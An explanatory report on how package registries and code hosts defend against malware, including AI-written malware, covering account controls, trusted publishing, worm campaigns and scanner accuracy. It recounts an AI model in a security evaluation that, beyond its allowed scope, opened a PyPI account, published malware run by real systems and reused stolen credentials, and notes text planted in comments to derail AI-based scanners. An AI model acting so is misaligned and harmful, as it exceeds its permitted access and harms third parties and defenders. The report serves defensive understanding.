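# How code hosts, package registries and file services handle AI-generated malware, and what they owe the public

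## Code hosts, package registries and how malware spreads through them

Code hosts and package registries are online services through which programmers share software, and almost every modern program depends on them. A developer who needs to read a spreadsheet or send a web request typically downloads a free component that somebody else has published, and that component usually brings several more with it. Attackers upload malicious software, or malware, to the same services in the same way as everyone else and wait for someone to install it. AI systems can write the malicious code and the descriptions that make it look legitimate, and in one case in 2026 a model opened an account and published the malware itself.

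### The platforms

A repository host stores source code and its change history, and lets other people read, copy or download the code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest. Each project there has a repository, a folder whose front page (the README) explains what the code does. Many projects also attach finished programs that visitors can download and run.

A package registry has a narrower job, as a public index from which an installer program fetches components by name. JavaScript programmers use npm and Python programmers use PyPI, the Python Package Index. A package is "a bundle of pre-written code" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). GitHub owns npm, as the technology news site The Stack notes, so Microsoft owns both the main JavaScript registry and the largest repository host. The non-profit Python Software Foundation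 owns PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) names two people in security posts, both supported by an outside funder, and ends with a request for donations. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Anyone with a free account can publish on either registry.

Model hubs let people share machine-learning models, much as repository hosts let them share code. The best known is run by the company Hugging Face and offers trained AI models and data sets for training them. A model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, but some file formats can also carry code that runs when a user loads the model.

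Registries for agent skills are newer. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing, writing files or running commands, and a skill is an add-on of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026), which draws on the group's database of malware reports, dates the first skill registries to January 2026. One of them is ClawHub, which serves an agent called OpenClaw. Attackers began using the registries almost at once. By mid-2026 the security company ESET had examined 900,000 skills in public repositories and found thousands that were outright malicious, according to Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026).

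File-sharing services such as Dropbox and Google Drive accept any file and return a link to it, and they treat programs much like other files. Attackers mostly use them to store the second stage of an attack, which would look suspicious on a package registry.

### What an install command does

When a developer runs the command "npm install" or "pip install" (pip is Python's standard installer) followed by a package's name, the installer finds the package in the registry and downloads the newest version, unless the developer has asked for a particular one. It then does the same for the package's dependencies, meaning the other packages it needs, and for their dependencies in turn. One short command can bring in hundreds of packages, most of which the developer has never heard of.

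Some packages contain an install script, code that runs automatically when the package is installed. Legitimate packages use it for tasks such as compiling a component for the user's machine. It is nearly ideal for attackers because the victim only has to install the package, not use it. For years npm ran these scripts without asking. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12, released in July 2026, runs a dependency's install script only if the developer has explicitly allowed it. The installer silently skips the rest, according to npm's documentation. Developers on older versions do not get the new default.

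The change blocks one route for malware but leaves another open, because a package's code also runs when a program imports (loads) it. Python packages can run code both at installation and on import, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, notes that this is how packaging works, not a bug. Attackers already use the second route. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes an npm campaign that used no install scripts. Developers who followed the README loaded the package in the ordinary way, which started the infection.

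### One malicious package from upload to theft

Suppose a popular npm library called example-tables turns data into neat tables. The library and its impostor are fictitious, but each step below is common.

1. The attacker opens an npm account with a throwaway email address. The registry could refuse such addresses, or limit how much a brand-new account may publish.
2. He uploads a package under the name exmaple-tables, with two letters swapped, the real library's description pasted in and a short install script. The registry could compare the name with those of popular packages, and could scan the files before anyone can install them.
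3. A developer in a hurry types the name wrong. Her installer fetches the impostor and, if she runs an older version of npm, executes the script with all the permissions she has on her own computer. The best defence at this point sits in the installer, which can refuse the script or ignore very recent releases.
4. The script steals nothing itself. It is a loader (some people say dropper), a small first-stage program that checks which operating system it has landed on, downloads a second program from somewhere else and starts it. That second program is the payload, the part that does the harm. The registry's scanner may never see it, because the attacker never uploaded it there. The service that hosts the payload could take it down, if somebody tells that service.
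5. The payload collects saved passwords, keys to cloud accounts and publishing tokens, which are long strings of characters that let software publish on the developer's behalf. It sends them to the attacker. No platform can bring them back, but a platform that issued a token can cancel it.
6. A researcher notices the package and reports it. The registry blocks further installs, then looks for other packages by the same hand.

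Steps 4 and 6 often involve different companies, which work at different speeds. The security firm CloudSEK analyzed an npm campaign that used one-letter misspellings. The packages were up for 84 minutes, but the payload stayed available for roughly 39 hours after that. Removing the packages did not help anyone who had already run a loader, and a loader that had failed the first time could still have found its payload the next day.

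Step 5 can also help the attacker spread more malware. If the stolen tokens include one for npm or PyPI, he no longer needs a fake name, because he can publish as the developer. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on developers' machines steals tokens, attackers use the tokens to poison more packages, and those packages reach more developers' machines.

### Two routes in

The package in the example was malicious from its first day, so its author had to trick people into installing it. The usual method is a misleading name. Typosquatting relies on typing errors, like the swapped letters above. Dependency confusion targets companies that keep private packages for internal use. The attacker gives a package on the public registry the same name as a private one, and a badly configured installer fetches the public copy. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a 2026 study of the package names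 that AI models invent, dates the public disclosure of dependency confusion to 2021. Typosquatting is older.

In an account takeover, the attacker instead gains control of a package that people already want, through its maintainer's account, token or build system. North Korean hackers did this to the JavaScript libraries debug and chalk in September 2025 and to axios in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026). In each case they deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update, which went to every organisation that automatically pulled the latest version. AWS, citing the security company Wiz, reports that the debug and chalk compromise reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

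Taking over a popular package can bring attackers far more downloads than publishing a new malicious one. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Their total of 40,000 downloads is about what axios, at more than 100 million a week, receives in four minutes. New malicious projects are far more common than takeovers, however. PyPI says they account for most of the malware it sees. For most of the first quarter of 2026, takeovers made up less than a tenth of the weekly reports that OpenSourceMalware recorded, before a surge in the spring.

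A defence against takeovers can be useless against typosquats. A dependency cooldown is an installer setting that ignores releases newer than a chosen age, such as three days. It works well against takeovers because so many people watch popular packages that a poisoned version is usually removed within hours. But it doesn't stop a typosquat that has gone unnoticed for six months. Pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency, has the same limit. It keeps a project on the last good version of axios, but if the developer chose a malicious package to begin with, it keeps the project on that package. For this reason, OpenSourceMalware warns that the attention takeovers receive can mislead people about what protects them.

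Registries also have to handle impostor and hijacked packages differently. An impostor usually comes from an account with no history and has a name that resembles another package's, and a registry can treat both facts as grounds for suspicion. A hijacked package has years of good history, so it is more useful to prevent the hijacking, through stronger logins for maintainers and trusted publishing. In trusted publishing, a verified build system publishes with a short-lived credential instead of a stored token that a thief could reuse. A registry can delete an impostor outright, but a hijacked project has users, who may number in the millions, waiting while the registry removes only the poisoned versions and returns the project to its owner.

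AWS has seen some attackers publish useful software and maintain it for weeks or months, fixing bugs like any other maintainer, before adding malicious code. Others first join an existing project as helpful contributors. Defences against stolen accounts and misleading names don't fit these cases well, because the attackers use neither.

### Three meanings of "AI-generated"

The term "AI-generated malware" may refer to the code, the text around it, or the act of publishing it. These are separate problems for a platform.

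The Hacker News (2026) reported in April on PromptMink, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group. One of the campaign's npm packages showed signs of being "vibe-coded", meaning that someone described the program in ordinary language and an AI system wrote it. Like nearly all such judgements, this one is inferred from the finished code. AI-written code matters to a registry mainly because attackers can produce many variants of their malware, so a scanner that looks for exact copies of known malware misses more of them.

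In PromptMink, an AI coding agent also installed malware it had not written, as a careless human developer might have done. Pezo's *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* found that in February 2026 an agent working on a cryptocurrency trading project added one of the campaign's malicious packages as a dependency. Anthropic's Claude Opus is listed as a co-author of that change.

Broken English, thin documentation and obvious copying used to make malicious packages easier to spot. AWS reports that generative AI removes many of those signals, since an attacker can now surround a backdoor with convincing documentation, a plausible change history and invented maintainers. Fake GitHub repositories with polished, apparently machine-written README files are the familiar example. The malware itself may be old and written entirely by humans. The text is meant to persuade a person or, increasingly, an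 AI agent that reads the README and acts on it.

The best-documented case of an AI model publishing malware to a package registry was an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional firm. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found a document instructing the firm's new staff to install a PyPI package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package under that name, looked for an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published the package. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used the scanner's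 credentials to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew its first explanation, that the model had believed the registry was part of the exercise.

Automation alone does not show that an AI agent was at work, because an ordinary script can also create accounts and packages. In August 2026 an attacker published 846 malicious components on npm, a few from each of many accounts with random-looking names. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker apparently automated parts of the account and package creation.

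### Slopsquatting

AI can also lead developers to install malware. A language model writes code that is likely given its training and does not necessarily check the registry, so it sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name before anyone else does and publishes malware under it. A developer who follows the model's recommendation then installs the malware without mistyping anything. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) classes slopsquatting as the AI-era variant of older package-name attacks, since the attacker no longer has to wait for a typing error or a leaked internal name.

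A harmless case shows how such a name spreads. Somebody apparently asked an AI system to write instructions for coding agents, and the instructions mentioned react-codeshift, an npm package that did not exist. Other people copied them. By the time a researcher at the security company Aikido noticed the name, it was in 237 repositories, and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese. The researcher registered the name before an attacker could, and the package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to AI agents following the instructions.

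It is harder to tell whether attackers have used slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware put "AI slopsquatting" in the title of its report on the 700 npm packages that ran on import, but says in the text that the names may be randomly generated. Sonatype's 846 components seem to be part of the same wave, judging by their version numbers and how they fetch their payload. Sonatype describes their names as combinations of a few recurring terms. A name that sounds as if a chatbot made it up is weak evidence that a chatbot ever recommended it. Slopsquatting also doesn't require AI-written malware, because an attacker can publish ordinary malware under the invented name.

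### The questions for a platform

The people who run these services have to decide who may publish and what newcomers must prove first. They need to know what a scanner can catch before release, how many harmless uploads it will wrongly block, and whether the same methods work on AI models and agent skills. When a report comes in, they have to judge it, find the rest of the campaign and remove it without breaking the projects that depend on a hijacked package. Another question is how long this takes and when to start counting. It is also unsettled whether the volume of AI-generated malware changes the nature of these problems or only adds to the workload. The remaining questions are what the law already requires of hosts, and which further duties would be fair to impose on a Microsoft subsidiary, a non-profit that asks for donations, and a file-sharing service that was never meant to distribute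 software.

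## Controlling who can publish

A registry that lets anyone publish still decides how hard it is to open an account, how hard it is to steal one and what a thief can do with it. Both npm and PyPI have tightened all three since 2024, mostly in response to attacks.

### Signing up

PyPI requires new users to solve a captcha and confirm an email address, and it limits how fast they can act. By June 2024, bots were getting past these checks and registering accounts in bulk with Microsoft's free email addresses, so PyPI banned outlook.com and hotmail.com, according to its *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024). The ban also shut out honest newcomers who used those addresses. A year later, PyPI banned inbox.ru after somebody registered a large number of accounts, possibly as a dry run for a bigger attack. A user had alerted PyPI after an AI model recommended a project that did not exist, according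 to *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025).

In the second half of 2026 PyPI began checking the reputation of each email address and rejecting disposable ones, and it allowed Outlook addresses again. This rule is better because it barely inconveniences honest people, but it won't stop someone who needs only one account. The Anthropic model that published malware on PyPI looked for an email provider that the registry had not blocked.

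### Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. PyPI has required it since January 2024. The common version is a six-digit code from a phone app, which a fake login page can collect and use immediately. A passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, works only on the real site, so a fake page gets nothing it can use. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of its active users had a phishing-resistant method by the end of 2025, and that those who still use codes must also confirm logins by email. npm has steered new users to passkeys since autumn 2025, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

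Phishing matters because attackers can use stolen credentials quickly. In September 2025, attackers phished the maintainer of the packages debug and chalk and published a malicious release 16 minutes after getting his credentials, according to a figure from the security firm Sygnia cited in Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026).

2FA protects logins, but many releases come from automated build systems, which have no phone and have traditionally used a stored publishing token instead. npm revoked its old long-lived tokens in December 2025 and limits the newer kind to 90 days, but a maintainer can still create a token that bypasses 2FA. The Hacker News (2026) described a plan under which these tokens could no longer be used to change passwords or add maintainers from August 2026, and later could no longer be used to publish directly. npm is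 aiming to make the later change in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). Until then, anyone who steals one of these tokens can publish with it.

Nor does 2FA say anything about whether a publisher is honest, or human. An ordinary program can calculate the six-digit codes.

### Choosing a name

PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. It automatically flags names that look like typosquats when somebody creates a project. Such a check should catch exmaple-tables, the impostor from the earlier example. It is much weaker against slopsquatting, because a name that a chatbot made up may not resemble any existing package.

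### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing gets rid of the stored token. On npm, which has offered it since July 2025, the maintainer of the real example-tables would take these steps.

1. She publishes the first version by hand, because npm allows the set-up only for a package that already exists, as Bahmutov (2026), in *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions*, points out.
2. In the package's settings she names the repository and the workflow that may publish. A workflow is a file of instructions that a build service, such as GitHub Actions, follows to test, build and release software.
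3. When she makes a release, the workflow runs and GitHub issues it a signed identity token, which states the repository and workflow it belongs to.
4. npm checks the signature and compares the details with her settings. If they match, it exchanges the identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow publishes the new version.

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing, and over 20% of the year's file uploads came through it. Adoption was quick for a voluntary feature, but almost four in five uploads still used older methods.

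npm still accepts tokens and manual releases after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, unless the maintainer also selects a setting that disallows tokens. The axios project had a gap of this kind in March 2026, when the workflow for one of its older release lines had never moved to trusted publishing.

GitHub notes that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, researchers take that as a hint that somebody is publishing with stolen credentials.

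### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. npm generates one automatically when a public package is published from a public GitHub or GitLab repository using trusted publishing. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included one.

A valid attestation is good evidence that a particular workflow in a particular repository produced this file. It rules out, for example, that a thief built a poisoned version on his own laptop and uploaded it as the project's own. It doesn't prove that the code is harmless, that the maintainer wanted the release, or that the repository is the one the user expects. An attacker who builds malware in his own public repository can get a valid attestation for it. A missing attestation means little, since npm creates none for private repositories or for CircleCI, the third build service it supports.

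### Limiting what a thief can do

Other controls are meant to limit what someone can do with a stolen credential. With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, a build system can submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve it with 2FA first, and the approval button stays locked until npm's malware scan finishes. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), new trusted-publishing set-ups can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. npm left direct publishing on for set-ups created before May 20, 2026. PyPI has no equivalent yet, though a proposal for one is in progress.

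npm also freezes accounts after suspicious changes. Attackers who get into an account often change its email address, create a new token and publish. Since June 2026, an email change on one of npm's most important accounts has triggered 72 hours in which nobody can publish from it or manage its tokens, and npm sends an alert to the old address, as GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) explains. The same happens after someone uses a recovery code, the backup for a lost second factor, which is how the axios attackers got around 2FA. In September GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) applied the recovery-code hold to everyone. That extension does not cover email changes.

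Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. A Python release often consists of several files, for different operating systems and Python versions, and maintainers used to be able to add files long after the release came out. An attacker with stolen publishing access could therefore have added a malicious file to an old version that users had pinned because they trusted it. PyPI knew of no case in which this had happened, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), but the hijacking of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, in March revived an old discussion of the restriction.

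The rule also affected legitimate projects, and PyPI's staff measured this before adopting it. Some projects add files late to support a new version of Python, but only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 more than two weeks after a release. A wider count in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects that had added late files for any reason in about a year, which suggested that the rule would block uploads from two or three projects a day. One maintainer complained that it broke his nightly rehearsal of the release process on PyPI's test site.

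### The Shai-Hulud worms

The original Shai-Hulud, in September 2025, was a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. Its install script stole publishing tokens from anyone who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. A second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, reached 796 packages. In response, GitHub sped up the introduction of trusted publishing, the natural defense against a worm that depends on stored tokens.

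Later attacks targeted build systems instead. On May 11, 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, in an attack that grew to 169 npm packages. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reported it the same day. Without phishing anyone, the attackers got their code to run inside TanStack's build system by proposing a change to the project, then took the short-lived credential from the build process at the moment of release. The malicious versions carried valid attestations because they appeared to npm to come from the right workflow in the right repository. Patch Day Alert believes this was the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid attestations.

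The attestations were accurate. TanStack's build system really had built those files, but it was running the attackers' code at the time.

Three weeks later, attackers took over a maintainer's account and published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm inside. They created temporary branches (side copies of the code) and added a fake release workflow with the file name npm expected. As Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, npm accepted that file name from any branch, so the rules protecting the main branch did not apply. Nobody checked the attestations, which accurately recorded the temporary branches. This seems to me the most instructive failure of the year because the evidence was public.

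 An installer that knew which branch Red Hat releases from could have refused the packages.

People claiming to belong to TeamPCP had published the source code of the group's worm in May, and OpenSourceMalware calls the Red Hat campaign the first confirmed reuse. The campaign spread to more than 80 packages and reached PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. A language model apparently translated the worm into Ruby, which would make that version AI-generated malware in the sense that a machine wrote the code.

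The largest of the copies, ChainDrop, appeared in August 2026. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that the security company Aikido found 1,381 infected versions of 868 packages, which together have two billion monthly downloads. (The headline's figure is for versions, not packages.) The attack began with the GitHub account of the maintainer of Keyv and Cacheable, two widely used libraries for storing data temporarily. The attackers put the malware straight into the projects' main branches, and new releases followed.

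Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool called OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Any GitHub user could start one of the project's workflows with a comment, and that workflow ran outsiders' code with permission to publish. npm has since stopped accepting publishing requests from workflows started by a comment.

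Staged publishing would probably have delayed most of these attacks, because the attacker could only have used the stolen credential to submit a version for approval. This protection depends on the maintainer noticing that a release in the queue isn't hers.

### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

Attackers didn't always need to get into a build system to publish to someone else's package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) covers a flaw that the company Bloom Security disclosed in October 2026. Until the first successful release from a trusted repository, npm identified it by its name and ignored the permanent repository number that GitHub includes in the identity token. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it, and then renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old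 name, add a workflow with the right file name and publish to the maintainer's package.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and tested the attack on its own packages. The exposed packages together had just over a million downloads a month, so most were obscure. Nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw before Bloom found it. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a hijacked release would have carried a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository.

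GitHub was slow to respond. It had described the danger of recycled names in April, when it changed its identity tokens to protect cloud services. Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced the fix on October 2. A new set-up now expires unless the maintainer publishes through it within 48 hours, and the first release ties the set-up to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement, GitHub did not say whether older set-ups got the same protection.

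### What the controls cost

Much of this work falls on volunteers. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and if it made staged publishing compulsory, somebody would have to approve every release by hand. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when a project has only one maintainer, who must approve their own releases. An April 2026 audit of the 113 most-downloaded npm packages rated 26 of them critical for this reason. One of them, glob, has had the same sole maintainer for 13 years.

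Compulsory trusted publishing would be harder to justify. npm accepts it only from the cloud services of GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI, so a volunteer who builds software on her own server can't use it. A requirement would force every npm publisher to have an account with one of three companies, including npm's owner, GitHub. PyPI is more flexible because it also accepts GitLab installations that organisations run themselves.

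The account holds and the 14-day rule seem to give the most protection for the burden they impose, because they affect few people and take away something thieves want. Compulsory staging makes sense for the few hundred packages whose hijacking would reach millions of machines, ideally with help for maintainers who work alone. For everyone else, a safe default that a maintainer can switch off is probably enough. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that many of GitHub's 2026 changes alter defaults instead of adding options.

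These controls all work better against account takeover than against impostors. An attacker with a new account, a passkey and a valid attestation can pass them all, so the registry also has to inspect the package's contents.

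## Scanning packages before release

Malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. Build tools and back doors both run system commands, and login libraries and password stealers both handle passwords. A scanner therefore has to judge the author's intent from what the code can do. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, trace most scanner errors to that judgement. They ran 11 detection tools on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages, then examined how each tool works to find out why it failed.

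### Five ways to examine a package

Take exmaple-tables, the fictitious impostor whose install script downloads a second program and starts it. A scanner could catch it in five ways.

A signature scanner compares files with fingerprints and fragments of known malware. It is quick and would catch exmaple-tables if the attacker had used the same loader before. It misses anything new, including a loader that an AI system has rewritten for each upload. It also misses some old malware. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, caught 80.6% of the malicious Python packages submitted to it from public collections.

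Static rules describe suspicious behaviour, such as an install script that fetches a program, so they can catch a loader nobody has seen before. It is hard to decide how much evidence a rule should require. In its static mode, Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.7% of the malware in the npm comparison but also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages. GENIE, whose rule for data theft requires at least three kinds of system data to flow to the same destination, raised almost no false alarms but caught only 46% of the malware. GuardDog does better overall than either by tracing whether data from a sensitive source reaches the network. It caught 89.9% and took under three seconds per package.

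Two of GuardDog's 22 rules produce over 90% of its detections, and one of them looks for abuse of install scripts. That rule worked well because 72% of the malicious packages in the test used such scripts. But npm 12 stopped running install scripts by default, which gives attackers a reason to put their code elsewhere. GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that assemble code at runtime and then run it.

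A sandbox is an isolated computer on which the scanner runs the package and records what it does. The package exmaple-tables has to download its payload however the attacker disguises it, and the sandbox can record the download. But a sandbox only records what happens during the test, and malware can wait, check whether it is on a test machine, or do nothing until a program calls a particular function. Harmless packages also open files and connections, so Packj's sandbox mode flagged about 64% of them.

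A trained classifier turns each package into numbers, such as how many files of each type it has or how random its text looks, and learns from examples which combinations are typical of malware. One such tool, SAP, almost never flagged a harmless package but missed about a third of the malicious ones. Classifiers also get worse at detecting newer malware. SAP's decision-tree version caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, because attackers' code had become shorter and plainer, though no more sophisticated, and so looked more like ordinary software. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect on PyPI, where a model trained on malware from 2021 and 2022 caught 80% of the malware from those years but only 53% from 2024.

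A language model can read the code and compare it with the package's description. A library that tidies tables shouldn't need to download a program, so exmaple-tables should stand out. The results depend heavily on how the tool uses the model. Guo and colleagues tested two tools that both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from a published description, has the model judge the code and then challenge its own verdict. It caught only 44% of the malware, partly because the model often reversed correct verdicts. IntelGuard, which caught 94%, retrieves similar known malware and gives it to the model for comparison, along with experts' explanations of why it is malicious.

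Attackers can interfere with a language model by writing text for it to read, a weakness that other scanning methods don't share. In June 2026 a wave of malicious PyPI packages included a JavaScript file with weapons-related text in a comment. A computer running the file skips comments, but a model reads them and may refuse to continue or lose track of its task. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* quotes the security company Socket, which found that static rules and behavioural checks still worked on the file. The trick threatens scanners that give the whole file to a model first. A registry can run conventional checks first, pass the model only the relevant code, and hold any package on which the model gives no verdict.

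The table shows six results from the npm comparison. The last column divides each tool's false alarms by the number of harmless packages.

| Tool | How it decides | Malware caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any sensitive function | 98.7% | 86% |
| Packj, sandbox mode | Behaviour when run | 95.5% | 64% |
| GuardDog | Static rules that follow data | 89.9% | 2.5% |
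| SAP, decision tree | Trained classifier | 65.6% | under 0.1% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model plus known cases | 93.8% | 1.5% |

The harmless packages were all popular ones, which tend to set off more false alarms than ordinary packages, so the last column may overstate false alarms. The team also used GuardDog to help find the code its experts judged, which may inflate GuardDog's results. These figures don't apply to AI model files, which need separate checks.

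### What false alarms cost

Even a 1.5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when a registry scans every package it receives. Of the 30,000 or more packages that npm receives each day, hundreds contain malicious code, according to GitHub. Suppose that 300 of 30,000 packages are malicious and that a scanner catches 90% of them, or 270. The scanner also flags 297 of the 29,700 harmless packages if its false-positive rate is 1%, or about 30 if the rate is 0.1%.

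Someone then has to review the alerts. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) allows about one minute per alert, a figure from an earlier study of PyPI's maintainers. That is enough for an obvious case. For packages whose code is harder to understand, ten minutes is an assumption.

| False-positive rate | Real malware flagged | False alarms | Daily review at 1 minute each | Daily review at 10 minutes each |
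|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 297 | 9.5 hours | 94.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 270 | 30 | 5 hours | 50 hours |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 1% scanner would keep about 12 people busy for eight hours a day, seven days a week. Cutting false alarms by nine tenths only about halves that work, because reviewers still have to confirm 270 pieces of real malware a day. Honest publishers benefit most, since 30 of their releases are wrongly stopped each day instead of 297. A registry would save reviewers more time by blocking the clearest cases automatically and leaving only the doubtful ones to people.

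The share of false alerts also depends on how much malware there is. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* cites Sonatype figures of around 46 malicious npm packages a day earlier in 2026. With 46 instead of 300, the same scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 41 malicious packages and 300 harmless ones, so most of its alerts would be wrong.

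Precision figures in research papers can mislead, because precision, the share of a scanner's alerts that are correct, depends on how many of the scanned packages are malicious. IntelGuard's precision was 98% in a test where almost half the packages were malicious. If it made errors at the same rate on a day's intake at npm that included 300 malicious packages, it would raise about 281 correct alerts and 440 false ones, and its precision would be 39%.

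### Laboratory scores and live use

The best evidence of how scanners perform in real conditions comes from a trial on PyPI by Montaruli and colleagues. Their detector is a trained classifier with an adjustable threshold, so users can choose to catch more malware or get fewer false alarms. In the laboratory it caught about 95% of malicious packages at a 1% false-positive rate. On 80 days of real PyPI uploads in late 2024, it caught 69%. The team then added those uploads to its training data and ran the detector on all 91,949 releases with source code that PyPI received over 37 days in spring 2025.

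Those releases included 216 malicious ones. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 92 of them, missed 124, and raised 81 false alarms, about two a day. At 1%, it caught 180 and raised 781 false alarms. PyPI's maintainers had told earlier researchers that they could spare about 20 minutes a week to review alerts. At a minute per alert, the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week at the stricter setting, within that limit, and about two and a half hours at the looser one. PyPI had started a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

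Even these catch rates may be too high, because they leave out malware that everybody missed. The 216 are packages that public databases listed as malicious or that the team confirmed after its detectors had flagged them.

A company that uses a limited set of packages can use a much looser detection threshold. The same team checked 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company depended on. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, the detector raised only 46 false alarms in 37 days. None of the releases was malicious, so the test could not measure how much malware the detector would catch. A second scan on the user's side still makes sense, because the user can tolerate an error rate that would produce too many false alarms for a registry to handle.

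Other detectors also did worse outside laboratory tests. Gao and colleagues' classifier, MALGUARD, reached 99.6% precision in their test. When they ran it on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks around the start of 2025, it flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. Most of the 31 false alarms were test projects that used suspicious functions but did no harm, and six were pranks.

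Laboratory tests of this kind may be too easy for another reason. Attackers often upload the same malicious code many times under different names. If researchers split their collection at random, as Gao and colleagues did, near-copies of a package can end up in both the training data and the test data. The detector's score then partly reflects how well it recognises code it was trained on.

Language-model tools have done better so far, though there is little evidence from live use. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PyGuard, which first compares a package's behaviour with 304 patterns drawn from the mistakes of older scanners, then uses a language model for cases the patterns don't settle. In the laboratory it raised two false alarms on 2,394 harmless packages and missed 19 of 2,363 malicious ones. The team ran it on PyPI from March to June 2024, when it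 flagged 233 packages. PyPI confirmed 219 as malicious and removed them. That is good precision, but the trial didn't measure how much malware PyGuard missed. On a separate set of more recent packages, its catch rate fell from 99% to 94%.

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) divides the analysis of a package among several AI agents. One plans the investigation, another decodes hidden text and a third looks up web addresses. On 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless Python packages, it caught 98.4% of the malware on the first attempt and raised two false alarms. Both came from a package with an unsafe programming habit that the system mistook for malice. The analysis took a median of four and a half minutes per package. To save computing time, CHASE reads only the installation file, the file that runs on import and the files that the import file loads. Toda and Mori intend it as a second stage, after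 a fast scanner has cleared most packages.

A two-stage design keeps the cost down, but malware that the first scanner misses never reaches the agents. The npm comparison illustrates the trade-off. Requiring both GuardDog and IntelGuard to flag a package raised precision to 99.5% but lowered the catch rate to 86%. Requiring only one flag gave a catch rate of 97%, with more false alarms. A registry could block packages that both tools flag and have a person review those that only one flags.

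### npm's five-minute hold

For years npm released packages first and checked them afterwards. In April 2026 GitHub explained that npm scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted on it. npm used human review because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

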